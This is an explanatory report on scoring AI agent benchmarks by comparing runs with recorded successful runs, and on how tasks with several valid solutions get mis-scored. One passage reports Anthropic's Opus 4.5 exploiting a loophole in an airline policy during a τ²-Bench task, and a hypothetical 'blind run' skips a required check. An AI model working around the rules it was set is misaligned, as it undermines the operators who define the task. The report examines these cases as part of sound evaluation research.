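# Successful agent runs as reference labels, and how tasks with several valid solutions are mis-scored

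## What an agent benchmark scores when there is no answer key

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring program that researchers use to measure how well AI agents do work such as changing a flight, editing a file or adjusting a setting on a phone. The makers of the benchmark know what they want done, and perhaps what the result should look like, but they often have no independent answer key listing the actions a good agent would take. A common substitute is a recording of a successful attempt, and they mark other agents by how closely they follow it. But a recording shows only one way of doing the task. If there are others, an agent can do the task properly and still lose marks.

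### Agents, tool calls and runs

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program called the agent harness passes its requests to other software and returns the results to the model. An agent's score therefore measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

Each request is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. In a sample from Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents*, the documentation of a commercial evaluation service, a home assistant calls the tool `set_temperature` with the location "Living Room" and the temperature 23. Some calls only read, such as looking up a calendar or searching a mailbox, while others write, meaning they change something outside the model.

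*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes the cycle for agents that talk with a user. The agent receives a task and, at each turn, either sends a message or makes a tool call. After a message, the turn passes to the user, usually played by a second language model. A tool call may change the environment or return an observation that only the agent sees, and the agent then continues. A run is the log of one whole attempt, including its actions, tool calls and observations. Researchers also call it a trajectory, transcript or trace.

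*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), an audit of four benchmark families for tool use, defines a benchmark task by the user's request, the starting state of the environment, the available tools and an expected outcome. The definition does not include the steps that lead to the outcome.

### A room to book

A small office task is enough to show the difficulty. The instruction is: "Book the meeting room for Tuesday at 10 if Ana and Ben are both free." The agent has a tool that reads one person's calendar, a tool that reports whether several people are free or busy at a given time, and a tool that books the room. Ana and Ben are in fact both free. Consider four runs:

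- The Ana-first run: read Ana's calendar, read Ben's calendar, book the room.
- The Ben-first run: read Ben's calendar, read Ana's calendar, book the room.
- The free/busy run: query free/busy for both people at once, book the room.
- The blind run: book the room without looking at anything.

The Ana-first, Ben-first and free/busy runs are valid. The blind run ends with the same booking but is invalid, because the instruction made the booking conditional and the agent never checked whether the condition held. It would have booked the room even if Ben had been busy. The benchmark has logged only the Ana-first run.

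Real tasks can be completed in many ways. Toolathlon, a benchmark of everyday and professional software chores, offers 604 tools across 32 applications, and its tasks take about 20 rounds of tool calls on average, according to *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026), a study of about 7,000 Toolathlon runs. An agent can make five independent look-ups in 120 orders. If it can use either of two tools for each look-up, there are 3,840 ways to gather the same information. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) describes listing all correct paths by hand as computationally infeasible. A task is open-ended, as the term is used here, when it allows so many tools and routes that nobody can write a step-by-step key covering them all.

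Besides differing in the order and choice of tools, valid runs may split a sub-goal into more or fewer calls, as the free/busy run does, or use different values for arguments that don't matter. *EnvFactory* (2026), a method for training tool-using agents, gives the `limit` parameter as an example of such an argument.

### Five things a benchmark may compare

If the makers want a program to check a new agent's run against the Ana-first run, they have to decide which part of the Ana-first run to compare, and the possible parts are quite different from one another.

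| What the benchmark compares | What that is in the Ana-first run |
|---|---|
| Final answer | "The room is booked for Tuesday at 10." |
| End state of the environment | A booking for Tuesday at 10 in the room's calendar |
| Set of tools used | The calendar reader and the booking tool |
| Ordered sequence of calls | Read Ana's calendar, read Ben's calendar, book the room |
| Next action at a given step | After reading Ana's calendar: read Ben's calendar |

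The final answer is what the agent tells the user. A scoring program can compare it with a reference text by counting shared words or by using an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether the two texts mean the same thing. ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*, part of the documentation for Google's toolkit for building agents, describes both methods. But the final answer may be false. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with a support agent that confirms a quiet-room request on a hotel booking but leaves the booking's special requests field empty.

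Comparing end states catches that case because the program inspects the records themselves. It does not settle whether the final answer is right, and a run can also pass the state check but fail the answer check. In one τ²-Bench task that Vaghasiya and colleagues reviewed, the database matched the expected state and all five expected tool actions matched too, but the run failed because its last message did not contain the string "1628". The user had asked what the remaining flights would cost once two reservations were cancelled, and the agent had correctly answered $708. The expected figure included the flights that the user was cancelling.

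Comparing sets of tools evaluates a run's path rather than its result. Lee reduces each run to its distinct tool names and measures how much two sets overlap, ignoring order, arguments and repetition. Google Cloud's "any-order match" keeps more of the run. Every call in the reference must appear in the new run, but order doesn't matter and extra calls aren't penalized.

Comparing ordered sequences is stricter. Google Cloud's "in-order match" requires the reference calls to appear in their original order but allows other calls between them. An "exact match" requires the same calls in the same order, with none added or missing, and ADK's trajectory criterion uses it by default. Path match means scoring a whole run against a reference in any of these ways, whether by tools or by calls.

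The last object, the next action, is scored mostly for agents that operate phones and computers through the screen. The agent does not carry out its own run. Instead, the program goes through the reference run and, at each step, shows the model the task and the history up to that point, prompts it for one action and compares that action with the logged one. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes this procedure, which this report calls step match. The comparison can allow small differences. On AndroidControl and AITZ, two collections of recorded tasks on Android phones, *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) counts a click as correct if it lands anywhere inside the target element's box, a scroll if it goes in the logged direction, and typed text if it matches the logged text. But a model that sensibly scrolls where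 the person in the recording clicked is still marked wrong.

Many benchmarks combine several of these. Vaghasiya and colleagues audited a version of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard that checks both the form of the function calls and the state of a simulator. τ²-Bench checks actions and wording as well as the database.

### Why a key for the result is no key for the path

For some of these objects, the makers may well have an oracle label, a correct answer known independently of any agent's attempt. They can write down what the room's calendar should contain without watching anyone book the room. But the correct end state does not determine the path to it. Let $\text{end}(\tau)$ be the state in which a run $\tau$ leaves the environment. Many runs lead to the same state, so the function cannot be inverted to recover the tools, their order or the right action at step two. In the room-booking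 task, all four runs, including the blind one, share the same end state and the sentence "The room is booked for Tuesday at 10."

Deriving an answer key for the result from a recorded solution is easier than the reverse. In τ-Bench, the forerunner of τ²-Bench, a known-good sequence of tool calls determines the target state. *A Matter of TASTE* explains that any run that reaches an equivalent state counts as solved, so a run doesn't have to repeat the recorded sequence.

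Anthropic advises against comparing paths in most cases, because agents regularly find valid approaches that a test's designers did not anticipate. There are still two decent reasons to do it. The first is that the path is sometimes part of the task. A developer may need to know that an update has not changed an established workflow, which is one of the uses ADK lists for its trajectory criterion, and the blind run shows how a correct result can hide a missing check. The second is that running agents in live environments is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, as *OpenCUA* (2025) argues in support of its own step-by-step benchmark for desktop agents. A live run also gives only one verdict at the end, while step match gives one for every action. *OpenCUA* acknowledges that earlier benchmarks of this type were weak because they usually allowed only one correct action per step, so it adds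 several hand-annotated options.

### Valid set, reference set and coverage

For a task $t$, the valid set $V(t)$ contains every run that would properly solve $t$. Nobody has observed most of these runs. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) use the same idea, with the symbol $\mathcal{G}(T)$, in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*. They argue that a task generally has no unique faithful run, so the ideal has to be a set. An agent that differs from one valid run at some step may be following another.

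The reference set $R(t)$ contains the runs that the benchmark accepts as correct. It depends on both the recordings and the scoring rule, because a lenient rule accepts runs that nobody recorded. $R(t)$ may therefore differ from $V(t)$. The benchmark wrongly fails runs in $V(t)$ but outside $R(t)$, and wrongly passes runs in $R(t)$ but outside $V(t)$. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) deals with the same gap in its study of coding agents. It defines a distance to the solution over an ideal set of solutions, but in its experiments replaces that set with a reference set that could be constructed in practice.

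For the room-booking task, $V(t)$ contains at least the Ana-first, Ben-first and free/busy runs. Only the Ana-first run was logged. $R(t)$ contains that run, and someone must choose a rule to determine what else, if anything, it contains.

Coverage is the share of an agent's valid solutions that the reference set accepts. If $\tau$ is a run that agent $\pi$ produces on task $t$, then

$$c_\pi(t) = \Pr\big[\,\tau \in R(t) \;\big|\; \tau \in V(t)\,\big].$$

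The subscript matters. Coverage is not a property of the benchmark alone, since two agents may solve the same task equally often and favour different routes. (For an agent that never solves the task, coverage is undefined.)

A version for single steps follows from the work of Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, on training agents to operate screens. At a state $s$ they write $\mathcal{A}^*(s)$ for the set of valid actions and $\tilde{a}(s)$ for the one action in the recording. An agent's probability of acting validly then has two parts, the probability of the recorded action and the probability of the valid alternatives, which they write $\eta_\pi(s)$. Coverage at that step is the recorded part divided by the sum:

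$$c_\pi(s) = \frac{\pi(\tilde{a}(s)\mid s)}{\pi(\tilde{a}(s)\mid s) + \eta_\pi(s)}.$$

Suppose a menu item and a keyboard shortcut both open the right window, and the person in the recording used the menu. In ten attempts, one agent picks the menu eight times and the shortcut once, while another picks the shortcut eight times and the menu once. Each makes one mistake, so both act validly nine times in ten. But coverage is 8/9 for the first agent and 1/9 for the second, so step match will rate the first much higher.

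Nobody can list all of $V(t)$, but people can often judge whether a particular run belongs to it. Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts read complete logs, then tested the benchmarks against the experts' verdict. Some runs are still hard to judge. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem from τ²-Bench, found a loophole in the airline's policy. The benchmark failed the run, but Anthropic thought the solution was better for the user. More logging would not settle whether that run belongs to $V(t)$, because the answer depends on whether the task was to serve the customer or to apply the policy as its makers understood it.

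### When an agent leaves the logged path

If another agent attempts the room-booking task and its log differs somewhere from the Ana-first run, the difference alone doesn't show that the agent made a mistake. Yang and colleagues note that a single action is valid if it equals the recorded one, but if it differs, it may be a mistake or a valid action that the recording doesn't contain. Treating a match as valid assumes that every recorded step was a good one, which is not always safe to assume about successful runs. *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?* (2024) reports that the GPT-3.5 runs that the tool-use benchmark ToolBench originally supplied as references included irrelevant tools.

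Still, straying from what most successful agents do is some evidence of trouble. Lee looked at cases in which the same model had both succeeded and failed at the same Toolathlon task, and compared each run with a consensus set, the tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs. Successful runs overlapped with this set more than failed ones did, by an average of 0.060 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 58% of the tasks with enough successes to analyse, successful runs also strongly resembled one another in the tools they used. But the average gap is small, and the consensus draws on successes from many models, whereas a benchmark with one logged run has only that run for comparison. Lee adds that any given tool in the consensus set may not be necessary for the task.

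Some benchmark makers now acknowledge in their scoring instructions that a task can have other valid solutions. The instructions to the LLM judge in *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) present the logged run "as a reference solution, not as the only valid solution". The judge and anyone who reads the score must still decide what an agent's departure from the logged run shows about the agent.

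## How a successful run is turned into a label

Evaluators must turn a logged run into an answer key before they can compare an agent with it. This takes six steps: collect runs, certify that they succeeded, choose among the successes, clean the log, split it into labels, and freeze the labels. Each step requires a decision, and a poor one leaves an error in the key that every later agent is scored against.

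### Collecting runs and certifying them

The people making the labels first decide who attempts the task, how often, and with how much help. The runs can come from many sources. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026), which compares agents by the probability each one assigns to the actions in a shared set of logs, uses logs of the agents under study, traces published by other researchers, and new runs by other models. The runs reflect the habits of whoever produced them, so if one model makes all the attempts, an approach it never takes cannot become a label.

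*HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) improves an agent by rewriting its harness. The training tasks come with correct answers but not the steps for reaching them, so the method runs the agent with both the question and the correct answer, up to five times per task. The final output must equal the known answer, and a second agent must confirm that the run called suitable tools and worked through what they returned instead of just repeating the answer. The method caches the first run that passes both checks as the task's reference. If all five attempts fail, the task gets no reference.

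Giving an agent the answer makes it more likely to succeed, but also changes the run. The agent may go straight to the right document and skip a search that an agent without the answer would need. The second agent can catch a run that merely restates the answer, but it is less clear how it would catch a search that found the right document only because the agent already knew the answer.

The makers next decide what counts as success. They may compare the final answer with a known one, inspect the end state, run tests, ask an LLM judge, or go by whether the user accepted the result. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker and a stronger check to select runs for training agents that operate computers. An evaluating agent inspects the result of each run in a broad collection of more than 100,000. For about 3,000 long and difficult runs, a task-specific program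 must also accept the outcome.

One of their examples shows why the certificate matters. The user wants the mail program Thunderbird switched to its Tags view and the Get Messages button hidden. Two attempts begin with the same five actions, but then one hides the whole header bar containing the button and the other hides only the button. The checking program inspects the saved settings and accepts only the second attempt, but a judge looking at the final screen might well have accepted both.

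Vaghasiya and colleagues found that success checkers make mistakes. If a checker passes an invalid run, that run becomes the reference label, so one mistake can affect the scores of other runs compared with it. In the room-booking task, a program that inspects only the room's calendar would pass the blind run, in which the agent didn't check whether Ben was free. User acceptance is no safer, since a user who sees the booking may never learn that the agent skipped this check.

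### Choosing, cleaning and cutting

When several runs succeed, Jiang and colleagues use the first as the reference. Two methods for training agents use opposite rules. *Beyond Outcome Feedback* (2026) starts with the successful run that has the best quality score and later compares rival successes by length, then by invalid actions, then by corrected actions. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) takes the longest successful run, because it contains the most steps that a failed run might share. Both rules are reasonable for training, where the reference is a source of examples, but in a benchmark they would produce different answer keys from the same logs.

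Suppose all four room-booking runs are in the log and the only certificate is the state of the calendar. The shortest success is then the blind run, which makes a single call. With that run as the reference, exact match would fail the three valid runs and pass the invalid one. With a better certificate, the shortest success is the free/busy run, but Ana-first and Ben-first tie for longest, and the task gives no basis for choosing between them. Choosing the strongest model's run avoids some clumsy references, but it favours agents that happen to work the same way.

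The next step is to clean the runs, which requires deciding what to treat as noise. *GUI-CC* (2026), a benchmark for models that simulate phone screens, starts from a large set of recorded phone sessions. It drops failed, repetitive and structurally abnormal runs and keeps those of moderate length. Because logs may contain "missing operations or off-record state changes", the log of a successful run can omit a step that the success depended on. *GUI-CC* then uses GPT-5.5 to examine each action together with the screens before and after it, and discards any run with an implausible transition.

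Cleaning can also remove too much. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization* deletes invalid steps and steps that change nothing. A benchmark that did the same to its references might delete a pause that gave a page time to load, leaving a sequence that nobody had carried out. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* is more conservative with its long training runs. It rejects records with malformed tool calls or unproductive loops, but keeps a mistake if the log also includes the correction, and it keeps the steps of every retained run in their original order. This suits training, but if such a run were used as a label for step match, agents would have to copy the mistake to get credit for that step.

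The cleaned log then has to be cut into whatever the scoring program compares: a set of tools, an ordered sequence, or a series of next actions. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *PhGPO*, a method for training agents on long chains of tool calls, use the sequence. They keep only episodes whose reference sequence verifiably succeeds. During training, they compare a new run with the reference position by position:

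$$q = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{I}\big[\text{tool}(a_t)=\text{tool}(a_t^*)\big].$$

$a_t$ is the agent's call at step $t$, $a_t^*$ is the reference call at the same step, and the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if both calls use the same tool and 0 otherwise. With the Ana-first run as the reference, the Ben-first run scores 1 because the formula ignores arguments. The free/busy run and the blind run both score 0. An agent that checks the time and then copies the Ana-first run exactly scores only 1/3, because the extra call shifts all the later calls by one step.

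The score also affects what the agent learns. PhGPO borrows from the way ants strengthen a trail. After a successful run, it raises the weight of each transition between tools in proportion to $q$, and old weights fade. A successful run whose route scores 0 adds no weight. In one example, which runs from a web search to executing a command, the transitions in the reference come to dominate during training and the others fade.

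Li and colleagues acknowledge that "a task can sometimes be completed through a valid alternative tool-use path" even if the match is imperfect. They therefore report task success separately, which GPT-4o judges from the outcome. The two measures can rank training methods differently. On TOUCAN, a large collection of synthetic tool-use tasks, Qwen2.5-7B had a higher match ratio when trained with TreeRL than with StepTool (30.65% versus 19.75%) but completed fewer tasks (18.74% versus 20.86%).

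### Frozen labels and live tasks

Freezing the labels makes results repeatable, but it places every agent in situations that another agent or person created. *Agent Behavior Maps* lists the mismatch between shared runs and each agent's own behaviour as one drawback of its method. Yang and colleagues point out that the mismatch grows over a long task, because one early mistake can take an agent to screens that the recordings hardly cover.

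The *NorthCUA Technical Report* gives results for both next-action labels and live tasks. To make a web agent faster, the team added a small component that selects an operation and a control on the page directly, without generating text. They cut recorded web runs into decision states and labelled each with the next recorded action. On 6,087 test states, the faster agent chose the recorded operation and control 85.4% of the time, against 85.0% for the original. When the whole action had to match, including typed text and other arguments, the faster agent scored 64.0% and the original 64.6%.

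The two agents had almost equal step-match scores on the test states. But on the 812 live tasks of WebArena-Verified, a benchmark of work on websites, the faster agent completed 481 and the original completed 521. The team describes the offline figures as "reference-matching outcomes, distinct from environment success". The offline and live results aren't perfectly comparable, because the live agent used different settings and passed uncertain choices back to the text generator.

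In 1,403 test states, the faster agent chose the recorded operation and target, but its complete action did not match the recorded one. In 935 of those states, it called the right tool with different argument values. An exact comparison cannot distinguish a worse search phrase from one that would have found the same page.

Once references are frozen, they may also be used to describe the benchmark. *A Matter of TASTE* attaches a gold tool sequence to every task and measures a benchmark's variety by how much those sequences differ. If tasks have other valid solutions, two tasks can count as structurally different even though the same tool sequence would solve both.

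### References from people and references that come before the task

References can also come from people. *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, has experts write the intended sequence of tool calls. For *ElderBench* (2026), which tests phone agents on tasks for older adults, people record several valid runs of each task on real phones "to avoid dependence on a single golden path". *OpenCUA* adds alternatives for individual steps, but an agent must still stop at exactly the right step.

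People can often complete tasks that current agents cannot, so hard tasks can still be labelled. They may also understand the purpose of the request, which a program that inspects the end state does not take into account. But people have habits too, so someone who always uses menus will record only solutions that use menus.

In tool-first synthesis, test makers first choose some tools, and a language model then writes a task that calls for them. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (2026) describes this as the standard way to build tests of tool search, in which a program must find the right tools in a large library. It objects that existing methods score against "a single, rigidly annotated target".

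ToolBench, a collection from 2023, already used this practice. Its makers sampled tools, had ChatGPT write instructions to suit them, and then had ChatGPT search for a chain of calls that carried out each instruction. These chains serve as the solutions. According to *MagicSelector* (2026), ToolBench contains 16,464 tools in 49 categories and about 126,000 pairs of instructions and solutions.

Later work has sometimes treated ToolBench's annotations as more than that. *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (2025) calls each task's annotated tool set the "oracle" and replaces it with tools that a search model found. On one part of ToolBench, this lowered GPT-3.5's pass rate by 11.4 points to 50.6%. The annotated tools were clearly more useful than the retrieved ones, but the result does not rule out other sets that would have worked equally well, so the annotation is not an oracle label for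 which tools a task needs.

He, Dai and colleagues (2025) choose the tools for *TRAJECT-Bench* more carefully. They start from a public marketplace, pick ten domains such as travel and finance, and run each tool to check that it works. Where several tools do the same job, they keep one, "to avoid ambiguity and ensure deterministic trajectory evaluation". For tasks with independent calls, a language model proposes a set of tools and fills in the arguments. For tasks in which one call depends on another, they draw a graph with an arrow from one tool to another whenever the first tool's output can be the second's input. They then design chains by hand and have a model fill in the details.

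A model writes the requests only after this step. Each set of independent calls gets two versions of the request, a simple one that states the needs plainly and a hard one that hints at them. The paths and requests then go through automatic checks and human review. The result is 5,670 requests covering 1,228 tools.

Removing duplicate tools is an attempt to make the reference run the only valid solution. In the room-booking task, this would mean deleting the free/busy tool, because the calendar reader does the same job. The Ana-first run would then be much closer to the only solution, though an agent could still make its first two calls in either order. The drawback is that the set of tools becomes tidier than many agents will find in practice. Some overlap also remains, because He and colleagues keep similar tools that take different arguments.

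Each run gets several scores. Exact match requires the right tool names, inclusion is the share of reference tools that the agent used, and a third measure checks the arguments. An LLM judge rates how well the path could satisfy the request, and another judgment compares the final answer with the reference answer. On the hard versions, GPT5-mini had an exact match of 0.155 and an answer accuracy of 0.380, so in at least 22.5% of cases it answered correctly without using exactly the reference tools.

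Some of those cases may be valid alternatives, but probably not most. The judge, which rates paths without relying on the reference, gave GPT5-mini an average of only 1.7 on the hard requests, compared with 8.2 on the simple ones. He et al. also note that models can answer from memory after calling the wrong tools, and that they often make redundant calls, which are enough to break an exact match. The gap between the two scores therefore doesn't measure how many runs were wrongly failed.

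### What a success proves

Scoring against a successful run involves inferring "this is how to do the task" from "this run succeeded". If the checker was right and the Ana-first run succeeded, its three calls were sufficient in that environment, so the run belongs to the valid set $V(t)$. Its success doesn't show whether each call was necessary.

A step is necessary only if every valid run contains it. Let $N(t)$ be the set of necessary steps and $\tau_0$ any one valid run. Then

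$$N(t)=\bigcap_{\tau\in V(t)}\text{steps}(\tau)\;\subseteq\;\text{steps}(\tau_0).$$

A successful run contains every necessary step but does not show which steps are necessary. It can prove that a step is unnecessary by succeeding without it. For example, the free/busy run succeeded without opening Ana's calendar, so that step is unnecessary even though the Ana-first run includes it. Only the booking call appears in all three known valid runs.

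It is a stronger claim still that the recorded action is the only valid one, and an agent's score may not show whether that is true. Yang and colleagues consider a decision with three possible actions, of which one is valid and recorded, one is valid but unrecorded, and one is wrong. Suppose two agents each choose the recorded action 60% of the time. The rest of the time, the first chooses the unrecorded valid action and the second chooses the wrong one. Both get a step match of 60%, even though all of the first agent's choices are valid. *DynSTEER* (2026), a method for evaluating agents in stages, states that "single-path matching inherently penalizes legitimate exploratory strategies".

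Agents often succeed by poor routes, which matters when a benchmark rewards efficiency. A common measure, success weighted by path length, gives a successful run of $\ell$ steps the score $L/\max(\ell, L)$, where $L$ is the length of the shortest path. *SciAgentGym* instead compares the run's length with that of an expert's run. If the expert took six calls on a task that needs three, an agent that also took six would get a full score, the same as an agent that took three. *DetourBench* (2026) avoids this by computing the minimum number of actions for each task, which is possible only when a benchmark's makers can work through all the routes.

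The stronger conclusions are sometimes justified, but they need a premise that the successful run can't establish, such as that the instructions prescribe the steps or that the tools allow only one way to complete the task.

Jiang and colleagues compare each failed run with the cached success and treat the first step at which they differ as the likely root of the failure. This can identify the wrong step. If an agent queries free/busy and then books the wrong hour, the first difference from the Ana-first run is the query, which was fine. The references were still very useful. When the team removed them, accuracy on a set of questions about telecom networks fell from 86.9% to 57.8%. The team can tolerate some bad diagnoses because they test every proposed change against known answers before keeping it. A benchmark that scores by path has no such second test, so the agent loses its mark just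 for taking a different path.

Another defence of matching is that an action outside the references is usually wrong. *MAGA* (2026), which trains one agent to imitate several specialised teachers, checked 900 single decisions. The trained agent's action matched no teacher and was wrong in 20.6% of cases, and matched no teacher and was right in 3.0%, so about one unmatched action in eight was correct. But this agent had learned from the same teachers it was compared with, and it had several of them to match. An agent trained differently and scored against a single run could well be right more often when it departs from the reference.

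### Tasks that no agent solved

If labels come only from successful runs, a task that no agent solves gets no label. A benchmark that scores by matching then has to leave it out, which makes the remaining tasks easier than the original ones. Suppose that each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $k$ attempts produce at least one reference is

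$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With five attempts, a task with $p=0.5$ gets a reference 97% of the time, but a task with $p=0.02$ gets one less than 10% of the time. Out of 50 tasks of each kind, about 48 of the easier ones and about five of the harder ones would get references. An agent with those same probabilities would solve 26% of the original tasks but about 46% of the labelled ones, without having improved. The hard tasks that get references usually have only one successful run, so their makers also know least about other valid solutions.

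Results in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* illustrate which tasks would go missing. Its largest model, NorthCUA-Pro, solved 583 of the 764 WebArena-Verified tasks confined to one website but only 17 of the 48 that involved several. WebArena-Verified has its own success checks, so it keeps the tasks the model failed. If its answer key had consisted only of NorthCUA-Pro's successes, tasks involving several websites would have fallen from 5.9% of the benchmark to 2.8%. The benchmark would then have had few tasks on which to detect that a later agent was much better at working across websites.

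How much this has distorted existing results is hard to establish. Li and colleagues keep only verified references, but their dataset figures do not show how many episodes the filter removed. For TRAJECT-Bench they list 5,870 requests, more than the 5,670 that He and colleagues report. In training, dropping tasks can be deliberate. The NorthCUA team runs each task at least five times and selects tasks with mixed outcomes, because its training method learns by comparing better and worse attempts at the same task. The method learns nothing from tasks that always fail, although these are also the tasks on which a benchmark could register the most progress.

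With extra help, an agent can complete some tasks that it fails at first. Jiang and colleagues give the agent the answer and, if it still fails, keep the task and analyse the failed run alone. The NorthCUA team records what a failed attempt revealed and uses it to guide the next one. On a spreadsheet dashboard task, the first attempt failed a check on colours, and the second, with revised guidance, passed all 26 checks. For a three-dimensional model of a greenhouse café, the team saved the scene whenever it passed an intermediate check, ran several new attempts from that point, and joined the successful stretches into one demonstration. This demonstration proves that the task can be done, but the agent relied on saved progress and repeated tries, which an agent under test may not have.

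## When two different runs count as the same solution

To credit a run that differs from its reference, a benchmark needs an equivalence rule, a rule for when two different actions or runs count as the same. Valid runs can differ in at least seven ways, and a rule that handles one may fail on another. Each example below differs from the Ana-first run, in which the agent reads Ana's calendar, then Ben's, and then books the room.

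| How valid runs differ | Example |
|---|---|
| Order of independent steps | Read Ben's calendar before Ana's |
| Substitutable tool | Check Ana with a free/busy query instead of opening her calendar |
| Finer or coarser division into calls | Send one free/busy query for both people instead of one for each |
| Harmless extra read | Look up the room's capacity before booking |
| Argument variant | Request 20 calendar entries instead of 50, when both lists reach Tuesday |
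| Different strategy | Put a provisional hold on the room, check both calendars, then confirm the hold |
| Different but acceptable end state | Title the booking "Meeting" instead of "Ana and Ben" |

The free/busy run combines two of these differences, since it uses another tool and makes fewer calls. A different strategy is harder to recognise because its steps don't clearly match steps in the reference. A different end state is a problem even for a benchmark that ignores the path. Two bookings of the same room may also differ in their reference numbers and creation times, so the benchmark needs a rule for deciding which end states count as the same. *StateForge* (2026), a method for generating tasks whose results a program can verify, provides each simulated environment with a policy for comparing states.

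### Counting the permitted orders

Differences in order are the easiest to formalize. Let $V$ be the set of calls that a task requires, and write $u \prec v$ if call $u$ must finish before call $v$ starts. This is a partial order because it leaves some pairs of calls unordered. *PowerDAG* (2026), which describes an agent system for analysing electricity grids, represents this order as a graph with an arrow from each call to the calls that depend on it. Two calls with no path of arrows between them can run in either order. A permitted sequence is any ordering of $V$ that follows all the arrows.

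Suppose a task has three independent reads, $a$, $b$ and $c$, followed by one write, $w$, that needs all three. The write has to come last, but the reads can come in any order:

$$3! = 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 6.$$

Tasks with steps that can be done in any order are fairly ordinary. In one workflow from *EA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how efficiently agents gather information and act, the agent reads training demands, room data and training options before it decides which options are eligible. If none of those reads needs another's result, the agent can do them in six different orders, and one logged run records only one of them. A benchmark that requires the recorded order will fail, on average, five out of six runs by an agent that makes no mistakes but picks the order at random.

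Each extra arrow reduces the number of possible orders. If $b$ needs the output of $a$, three orders remain. Separate chains increase the number quickly because an agent can switch between them. For example, two independent chains of three calls each can interleave in $\binom{6}{3} = 20$ ways.

Agents can also send several calls at once, and a list of one-call-at-a-time sequences leaves those runs out. *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (2025) and *C^3-Bench* (2025), two tests of tool use, therefore consider every combination of the calls whose prerequisites are complete as a possible next step. For the three reads, this gives 13 schedules: six with one read at a time, six with a pair and a single read, and one with all three together. *C^3-Bench* then classifies the schedules as optimal or suboptimal by length.

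The task determines whether the parallel schedules are valid. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which presents a checker called AgentPex, extracts from an airline agent's instructions the rule that the agent should make only one tool call at a time. Under that rule, seven of the 13 schedules are invalid.

Listing orders also misses solutions that use different calls. The search in *C^3-Bench* stops when a path contains as many calls as the annotated answer, so it only rearranges calls that an annotator wrote down. Given the Ana-first run, it would find the Ben-first run but not the free/busy run.

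### Where the arrows come from

The count is only as good as the arrows, and a log doesn't show which calls had to come first. *ParaAgent* (2026), a method for training agents to make calls in parallel, has a language model sort pairs of calls into four types:

- A value dependency: the later call needs an argument that only the earlier call can supply, such as a token.
- A state dependency: the later call needs something that the earlier call created or changed.
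- A soft dependency: the calls often appear in this order, but the user's request alone contains enough to make the later one.
- No dependency.

Only a value or state dependency fixes the order, and the model must name the exact argument or state involved. These definitions are sensible for deciding what can technically run in parallel. But in the room-booking task, the booking tool needs only a room and a time, and the user has supplied both. The calendar reads are therefore not hard prerequisites under these definitions, and the graph would permit all six orders of the three calls, including four in which the agent books the room before it has finished checking the calendars.

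The missing arrows come from the word "if" in the instruction. A partial order of required steps therefore has to include constraints from the task's rules as well as those from the software. No program can recover the constraints from the task's rules using only the tools' inputs and outputs.

### A formal equivalence and its gaps

El Hamraoui and colleagues, whose set of faithful runs $\mathcal{G}(T)$ appeared earlier, also say when a new run matches a member of the set. They reduce a run $\tau$ to a trace $\mathcal{X}(\tau)$ of its reads and writes at each step. The run succeeds if

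$$\exists\, \mathcal{X}^{(j)} \in \mathcal{G}(T) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathcal{X}(\tau) \equiv \mathcal{X}^{(j)}.$$

Two runs are equivalent, written $\equiv$, if they differ only in the order of independent reads or by "any bijective substitution of API paths that yields the same final environment state". An API path here is the particular call or route through the software, and a bijective substitution is one-to-one. Reordering makes the Ben-first run equivalent to the Ana-first run. Substitution allows an agent to replace reading Ana's calendar with a free/busy query about Ana.

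A rule like this sorts the valid runs into classes, so a benchmark needs one reference per class instead of one per run. On the natural reading, the room-booking task has at least two classes. The Ana-first and Ben-first runs share one, but the free/busy run falls outside it because it replaces two reads with a single query. Just before giving the definition, El Hamraoui and colleagues mention longer and shorter ways of dividing a sub-goal as a legitimate difference, but the definition doesn't include it. The free/busy run can still count as a success, but only if $\mathcal{G}(T)$ contains that run itself.

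The definition has other gaps. It doesn't cover a harmless extra read, which has no counterpart in the reference trace. It allows only reads to be reordered, not independent writes such as invitations to Ana and to Ben. It doesn't mention argument variants, and a run with a different but acceptable end state again needs its own entry in the set. It also doesn't define "independent" or "same".

Extra reads are also hard to classify. The paper is about drift, where an agent loses sight of its task, and its taxonomy counts a stretch of off-task reads as drift even when nothing in the environment changes. Someone has to judge whether looking up the room's capacity is relevant, and so whether it is a harmless read or the start of drift, because $\equiv$ doesn't determine this. The choice of equivalence hardly matters for the paper's own purpose, since its later definitions work with any choice,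 but a benchmark's scores depend directly on it.

### Comparing net outcomes

A much looser rule counts two runs as the same if they achieved the same thing, whatever steps they took. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, wrote such a rule as instructions to an LLM judge. They wanted to predict whether a run had succeeded by running the agent again on the same task and measuring how well the attempts agreed. The judge compares net effects, so if the agent makes a write and later reverses it, only the end result counts. Differences in the order of steps, repeated checks and harmless extra reads never make two runs different.

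They also measured agreement by action edits. If $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the sequences of action types in two runs, of lengths $T$ and $T'$, the similarity is

$$1 - \frac{\text{ED}(\sigma, \sigma')}{\max(T, T')},$$

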